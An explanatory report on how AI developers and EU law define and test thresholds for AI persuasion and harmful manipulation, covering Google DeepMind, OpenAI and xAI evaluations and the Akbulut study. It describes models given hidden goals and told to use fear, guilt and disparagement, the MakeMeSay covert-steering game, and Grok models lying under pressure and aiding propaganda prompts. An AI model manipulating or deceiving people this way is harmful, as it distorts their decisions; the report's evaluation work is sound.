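Anthropic considered a persuasion threshold and decided against it. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised the risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand their persuasive ability well enough to make commitments. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Like OpenAI, Anthropic deals with influence operations through its usage rules and investigations.

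xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has no threshold for persuasive ability either. Its closest equivalent is a limit on dishonesty. xAI undertook to release only models that lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its own view. That measures propensity, or how often a model behaves badly, whereas Google's threshold concerns efficacy, or how well manipulation works. A scrupulously honest model could pass and still be extremely persuasive, and half is a generous limit.

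In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 that includes large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. It has red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines for early warning, which resemble Google's critical levels and alert thresholds. Assessors classify a model by its abilities, where it will run and who might misuse it. The classification therefore accounts for exposure, which OpenAI's four levels left out, but the same model can be acceptable in one product and not in another. The laboratory judged that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and that none had crossed the red line.

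### What EU law requires

The EU has two sets of rules on AI manipulation. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, whoever built the model. Article 55 imposes duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how they can comply.

Article 5 prohibits an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four further conditions hold:

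1. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, nobody has to prove that the provider intended the harm. Ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself a breach.

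Harm to one person can be enough to violate Article 5. If the bank's chatbot from the first section plays on a customer's fear of poverty until she puts her savings into a ruinous fund, the bank may have broken the rule, even though the harm is far below Google's severe scale. A model that changes millions of votes with accurate arguments might well concern Google, but Article 5 would not apply because nobody's ability to decide has suffered.

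The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet Article 55. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a large part of the public or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

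The Code's definition is broader than Google's. A change in belief is enough, any kind of persuasion can count, and a campaign aimed at a handful of ministers qualifies. But "strategic" suggests a plan, so a chatbot that accidentally reinforces users' delusions may fall outside the definition. The definition in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is narrower than the Code's. It refers to the distortion of behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples, and leaves out high-stakes decision-makers.

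METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) helps show what the Code requires in practice. The framework looks like a company's policy, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a "hypothetical frontier AI developer". METR has also published a comparison of the August and November 2025 drafts.

METR interprets the Code as requiring measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on a model's abilities, including at least one tier that the developer's models have not yet reached. METR drafted such tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control. Under harmful manipulation, both drafts contain a note to define a measurable tier, followed by a blank. The November draft adds only a safeguard, monitoring for large-scale political propaganda.

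OpenAI has signed the Code but left the same gap. Its Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary, so the full version may contain a tier. If it doesn't, OpenAI's preference for monitoring is hard to reconcile with METR's reading that developers can use alternatives to tiers only for risks outside the Code's four specified risks. Google does define a level, although it is only loosely measurable.

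The main rules on manipulation are already in force:

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025, with fines from August 2025 | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

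Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the second rule.

### What evidence could show that a model had crossed the line

These definitions refer to different links between a message and the damage, so no single kind of evidence could settle them all.

| Threshold | Evidence that could show a crossing | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, medium | A lab study that compares the model with typical human persuasion | Nothing; OpenAI's models had reached it by 2025 |
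| OpenAI 2023, high | A natural experiment that finds a large shift across a country | An agreed meaning for "change agent" |
| OpenAI 2023, critical | Experiments in which nearly everyone acts against their own interest | Proof that people would do the same when the loss is serious |
| Google, harmful manipulation | Lab studies of belief and behaviour in several high-stakes contexts, with long follow-ups | Exposure, the world without generative AI, and a figure for "severe" |
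| EU Code, harmful manipulation | Lab studies for ability; takedown reports for actual campaigns | A measurable tier |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A transcript, and proof of what one person or group lost or was likely to lose | Proof that they would otherwise have decided differently |

Court filings and complaints may be the best evidence of a breach of Article 5, though they are nearly useless for estimating how common a harm is. A transcript can reveal the technique, and bank records can establish the loss. A regulator would still have to show that the victim would have decided differently without the manipulation. Lab studies could help by measuring how often the same technique changes that kind of decision.

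Google's threshold requires the longest chain of evidence. Suppose Google decided that severe scale meant $10 billion in losses, and tests found that a model could defraud one person in a thousand of $10,000. Swindlers would need a billion conversations to find a million victims. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation on Meta. At that rate, a billion conversations would cost about $3.7 billion, so the fraud would still be profitable on paper. Google can estimate the fraud's success rate before release, but it would need evidence from platforms, banks and the police to judge whether anyone could hold a billion such conversations without being stopped.

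## How models are tested against a persuasion threshold

Before releasing a model, a company has to judge its persuasive ability from tests on volunteers or other models, because nobody has yet used it to deceive the public. OpenAI did this for o1 in 2024, Google DeepMind for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 and xAI for Grok 4.20 in 2026. All three decided that the risk was low enough to release the models. Their tests measured quite different things, and none of them showed how a test score relates to severe harm.

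### OpenAI's rating of o1

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 with a medium rating for persuasion, the highest its framework then allowed for a released model. Much of the evidence came from r/changemyview, the forum the Zurich team used. OpenAI collected old posts and human replies, had the model write its own replies, and asked human raters to score how persuasive each one was. It estimated that a randomly chosen o1 reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply between 80 and 90 percent of the time.

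Chen and colleagues objected that the rating rested largely on perceived persuasiveness. The raters had not written the original posts, and OpenAI did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The score also counts wins without measuring their size. A model that is always slightly more persuasive than most commenters would score higher than one that is usually less persuasive but occasionally changes someone's life.

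The medium rating may still have been right. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that same month, another company's chatbot changed people's minds about as much as a persuasive video did. But it would have taken a high rating to block the release, and scores for forum replies are almost no evidence of whether a model could sway a country.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the flashcards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment that directly measured changes in the opinions of 610 British adults recruited through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini model. The researchers had told the model to win them over to a particular position and had given it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and could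 then donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

The flashcards make this test stricter than most lab studies, because the AI had to outperform a short written case rather than no argument at all.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind reported that the results were not near the alert threshold for manipulation.

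The comparison was probably too small to show whether Gemini 3 Pro was noticeably more persuasive than its predecessor. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, and half of each group started out opposed to the model's position, about 105 people per model could have switched sides. With groups of that size, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 19 percentage points or more, such as a rise from 50 to 69 percent.

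Google DeepMind also measured propensity, or how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone reach a decision. The company saw no sign that this made the model more effective, and it based its verdict mainly on efficacy because the threshold concerns misuse. This is consistent with the framework, but it means a model can become more manipulative towards ordinary users without getting closer to the threshold.

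Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Their own automated classifier flagged a small share of the replies as overtly harmful. The test did not measure whether the replies would persuade anyone.

### What an odds ratio means

Google DeepMind reports efficacy as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50 of 100 people who read flashcards sign a petition, the odds of signing are 50 ÷ 50, or 1. If 75 of 100 people who talk to an AI sign, the odds are 75 ÷ 25, or 3. The odds ratio is 3 ÷ 1, or 3, although the share of people who signed rose by only half. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the flashcards.

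An odds ratio is a poor measure of harm unless the baseline is also known, because the same ratio can correspond to very different numbers of people. If 1 percent of people would act after reading flashcards, an odds ratio of 3.6 raises the share to about 3.5 percent, or 25 more people in every thousand. If half would act after reading them, the same ratio raises the share to 78 percent, or 280 more in every thousand.

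### An alert threshold with no published value

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest odds ratio for changes in belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The card states that the model did not reach the alert threshold, but neither the card nor the Gemini 3 Pro report gives the threshold's value. If Google DeepMind sets the threshold as an odds ratio on these measures, outsiders can infer only that it is above 3.6.

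Gemini 3 Pro crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for hacking by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, but the company judged it below the critical level because it solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for manipulation, so there is no similar example of what crossing it looks like.

The odds ratio of 3.6 is also imprecise. Under the same assumptions about group sizes, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 6.5. Google DeepMind says it allows a safety margin for uncertainty when it judges whether a model may have reached a critical level, but it does not say how large the margin is for manipulation.

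The value of the alert threshold also matters between tests. If a model stays below it, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the critical level. The safety of that assumption depends on the gap between the two levels and how quickly models improve, and readers know neither for manipulation.

### The study of 10,101 people

The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues covered more places and subjects. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, with 10,101 participants in total. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation.

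The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to invent facts or deceive. The third read one-sided flashcards. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change differently depending on where a person started. If the person was neutral or already leaned towards the AI's position, their belief counted as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. If they leaned the other way, their belief counted as reversed when it crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counted as a reversal, but a larger move from 5 to 45 did not.

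The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts and combined across the three countries.

| Outcome | Flashcards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
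| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: preference reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: preference reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

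In policy, both versions of the AI did better than the flashcards on everything except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. In finance, both did better on everything except requests for an adviser. In health, the AI told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the flashcards did, but the AI with only a hidden goal was worse than the flashcards at strengthening preferences. Neither version had a detectable effect on behaviour in health.

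Finance had the study's largest odds ratio, 4.76, for strengthened preferences when the AI had been told to manipulate. But the AI strengthened a smaller share of preferences in finance (49 percent) than in policy (56 percent) or health (59 percent). The odds ratio was so large because the finance flashcards strengthened only 17 percent. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the flashcards may explain part of the difference between subjects. The health flashcards quoted supposed members of focus groups, which readers may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. A threshold set as an odds ratio would therefore depend partly on how persuasive the flashcards were.

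The model may also have contributed to the weak results in health. Participants rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5 in health and more than 4 in finance and policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. The researchers suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, a swindler who removed that training from a similar model might get better results.

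The behavioural results are harder to interpret than the changes in belief. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final view. An AI that changed someone's view would also change which petition they saw, and could gain signatures for its side without making anyone more willing to sign. In the finance test, people could invest their bonus in the portfolio they had just chosen, and doing so may show confidence in the choice more than obedience to the AI.

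None of the outcomes was harmful in itself. In some of the finance conversations, the model argued for the steadier of two funds, which would be good advice for many savers. The study shows that the model could change choices in either direction, but not how much worse off people would be if a dishonest adviser used the same methods.

### Whether one subject or country stands for others

Akbulut and colleagues concluded that results in any one of the three subjects did not reliably predict results in the others. This weakens the Gemini 3 Pro verdict, which came four months before the larger study and relied on British participants, petitions and donations. In the larger study, the model's highest odds ratio was 2.10 on policy and 4.76 in finance. The 3.6 from the company's release tests lies between them, so the model would fall below a threshold of 4, for example, in the release tests but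 exceed it in the finance test.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States much more than the results in those two countries differed from each other. Of the 24 comparisons involving India, 22 showed statistically significant differences, compared with 5 of the 12 between Britain and the United States. On health and policy, participants in India were more likely to give up money or agree to a further step, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

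These comparisons combined people who talked to the AI with people who read flashcards, so they show that outcomes differed between countries, but not that the AI's advantage over the flashcards differed. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions, India would stand out even if the AI had no effect anywhere. The researchers also adapted the policies, funds and bonuses to each country, which may account for some of the differences. The results still support their advice to test a model where people will use it, because a British result can't show what would happen in India.

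The researchers also note that they tested only text, so a persuasive voice or a fake video might have a different effect. They did not study highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, or conversations about mental health, companionship and romance. These are among the settings where a chatbot seems most likely to seriously harm an individual.

### Manipulative techniques and their results

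To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model read the policy conversations and mark eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as false promises and appeals to fear. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one cue in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or belittling another group.

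The AI gave more than three times as many manipulative replies when told to manipulate as when given only a hidden goal, but this made almost no difference to the policy results. It reversed 49 percent of opposing views with the instruction and 46 percent without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Just under 15 percent of people in each group gave up bonus money.

In some of the other experiments, instructions to manipulate did raise the share of strengthened preferences (in finance) and of both kinds of belief change (in health). The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether cues caused the increases. The other model had also been told not to deceive, which could matter as much as the list of techniques.

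Individual cues had mixed results too. People were less likely to side with the AI after it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs after it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But these cues were not randomly assigned. If the model used guilt mainly on people who were resisting, their resistance would explain both the guilt and the failure to persuade them.

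Counting cues is unreliable. The AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labels only 57 percent of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. On a small number of the difficult cases, experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15 and their agreement with non-experts was slightly below 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A change of a few percentage points in a model's manipulation rate could therefore be due to the judge's labeling as much as to the model's behavior.

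The rate also depends on who the model is talking to. When another language model played the participant, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent if the model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent if it wasn't. Simulated users are much cheaper than volunteers, and Google DeepMind used them for part of its propensity test of Gemini 3 Pro. Results from simulated users may be useful for comparing models, but they are a poor estimate of how often real users would encounter manipulation.

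*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measured whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful at all. In August 2025, the models tested almost always tried when the topic was merely controversial or a conspiracy theory, and did so less often when it was clearly harmful. Newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse. Willingness matters for misuse because a persuasive model is of little use to a propagandist if it refuses to help. But a model's willingness doesn't show how many people it would persuade.

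### Grok 4.20 and the codeword game

xAI's test involved no people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) warns that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could produce disinformation on a large scale. To measure this ability, the company used MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI had used to test o1. One model gets a secret codeword and has up to 15 turns to make another model say it, without saying it first. If the codeword is "anchor", for instance, it might start a conversation about sailing. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword.

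Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games and the earlier Grok 4 won 13 percent, both against Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. xAI does not say how many games each model played. If each played 100, the difference of 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. It reasoned that MakeMeSay is a particularly simple test, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to have advanced abilities. That would be a good argument if persuading people required the same skills as the game. A person who can't swim one length of a pool won't swim the English Channel, but she may still be an excellent runner.

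Grok 4's results are direct evidence that the skills differ. It won only 13 percent of its MakeMeSay games, yet it moved people's attitudes by an average of 11.8 points when it argued openly for a position in the benchmarking experiments on college fees and the minimum wage. MakeMeSay requires the model to hide its goal while steering the conversation towards one arbitrary word. A model can fail by mentioning the word too early or making the topic too obvious, but neither mistake would matter much to someone using it to argue against a vaccine.

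A high score would also be difficult to interpret, because the tricks that work on a small language model may differ from those that work on people. The system card gives human scores for several of its biology and chemistry tests but none for this one. The result supports the narrow claim that Grok 4.20 was bad at getting Grok 3 Mini to say a word, but it is very weak evidence that Grok 4.20 poses little risk to people.

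Some of the card's other results are more relevant. Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions in 2 percent of test scenarios, down from 8 percent for Grok 4.1, and lied in 27 percent of cases on a test of honesty under pressure, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. Those results are encouraging for its own users, but it became easier to misuse through a system prompt, the standing instructions that someone gives a model when setting up a chatbot. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, as one written for a propaganda chatbot would, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 percent of scenarios, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4.

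### Later tests

Google DeepMind has since expanded its testing. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It has separate sections on threat models, outside testing and elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do).

The independent study *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was nearly three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children. In a separate persuasion experiment, experts who had practised against the AI could match it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

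This is consistent with the verdict on Gemini, because a model could outperform every professional persuader and still fall below Google's threshold for severe harm. But the tests did not examine whether the model is less persuasive than a skilled human, and readers who see "below the alert threshold" may well assume that it is.

### From a test score to severe harm

In 2025, Google DeepMind said its updated methods "more directly assess additional expected harm" in the real world, instead of focusing mainly on ability in isolation. But for manipulation, it did not publish a calculation that converts an odds ratio into an amount of harm. OpenAI and xAI did not publish one for their tests either.

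A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing steps. In the finance experiments, the AI told to manipulate reversed 65 percent of opposing preferences and the flashcards reversed 35 percent, a difference of 30 in every hundred people. Suppose a dishonest chatbot reaches a million savers who would otherwise have chosen the better of two funds, and each one who switches loses $1,000. If the whole lab effect carries over, they lose $300 million. If only 14 percent of it carries over, they lose $42 million. If all of it carries over and the chatbot reaches 10 million savers, they lose $3 billion. The test result is the same in all three cases, but only the last loss exceeds the $1 billion threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

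In the same report, Google DeepMind analyzed hacking in more depth than manipulation. It studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate, and used their estimates to interpret the model's test scores. Such estimates can be badly wrong, but other people can see the assumptions and dispute them. For manipulation, the company reports only that it focused on high-risk areas where its own experts thought severe harm was "least remote".

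Tadepalli points out that persuasion is a rare case in which test results for a vague, hard-to-measure skill can be checked against real-world events. In principle, these checks could supply the missing conversion from test results to real-world effects, but so far they mostly rule out very large ones.

The finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold is probably right for mass political persuasion, where much of the effect measured in the lab is likely to disappear. It is much less certain for a lonely or delusional person who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year, because a test conversation of five or more exchanges with a healthy volunteer may well underestimate the effect on that person.
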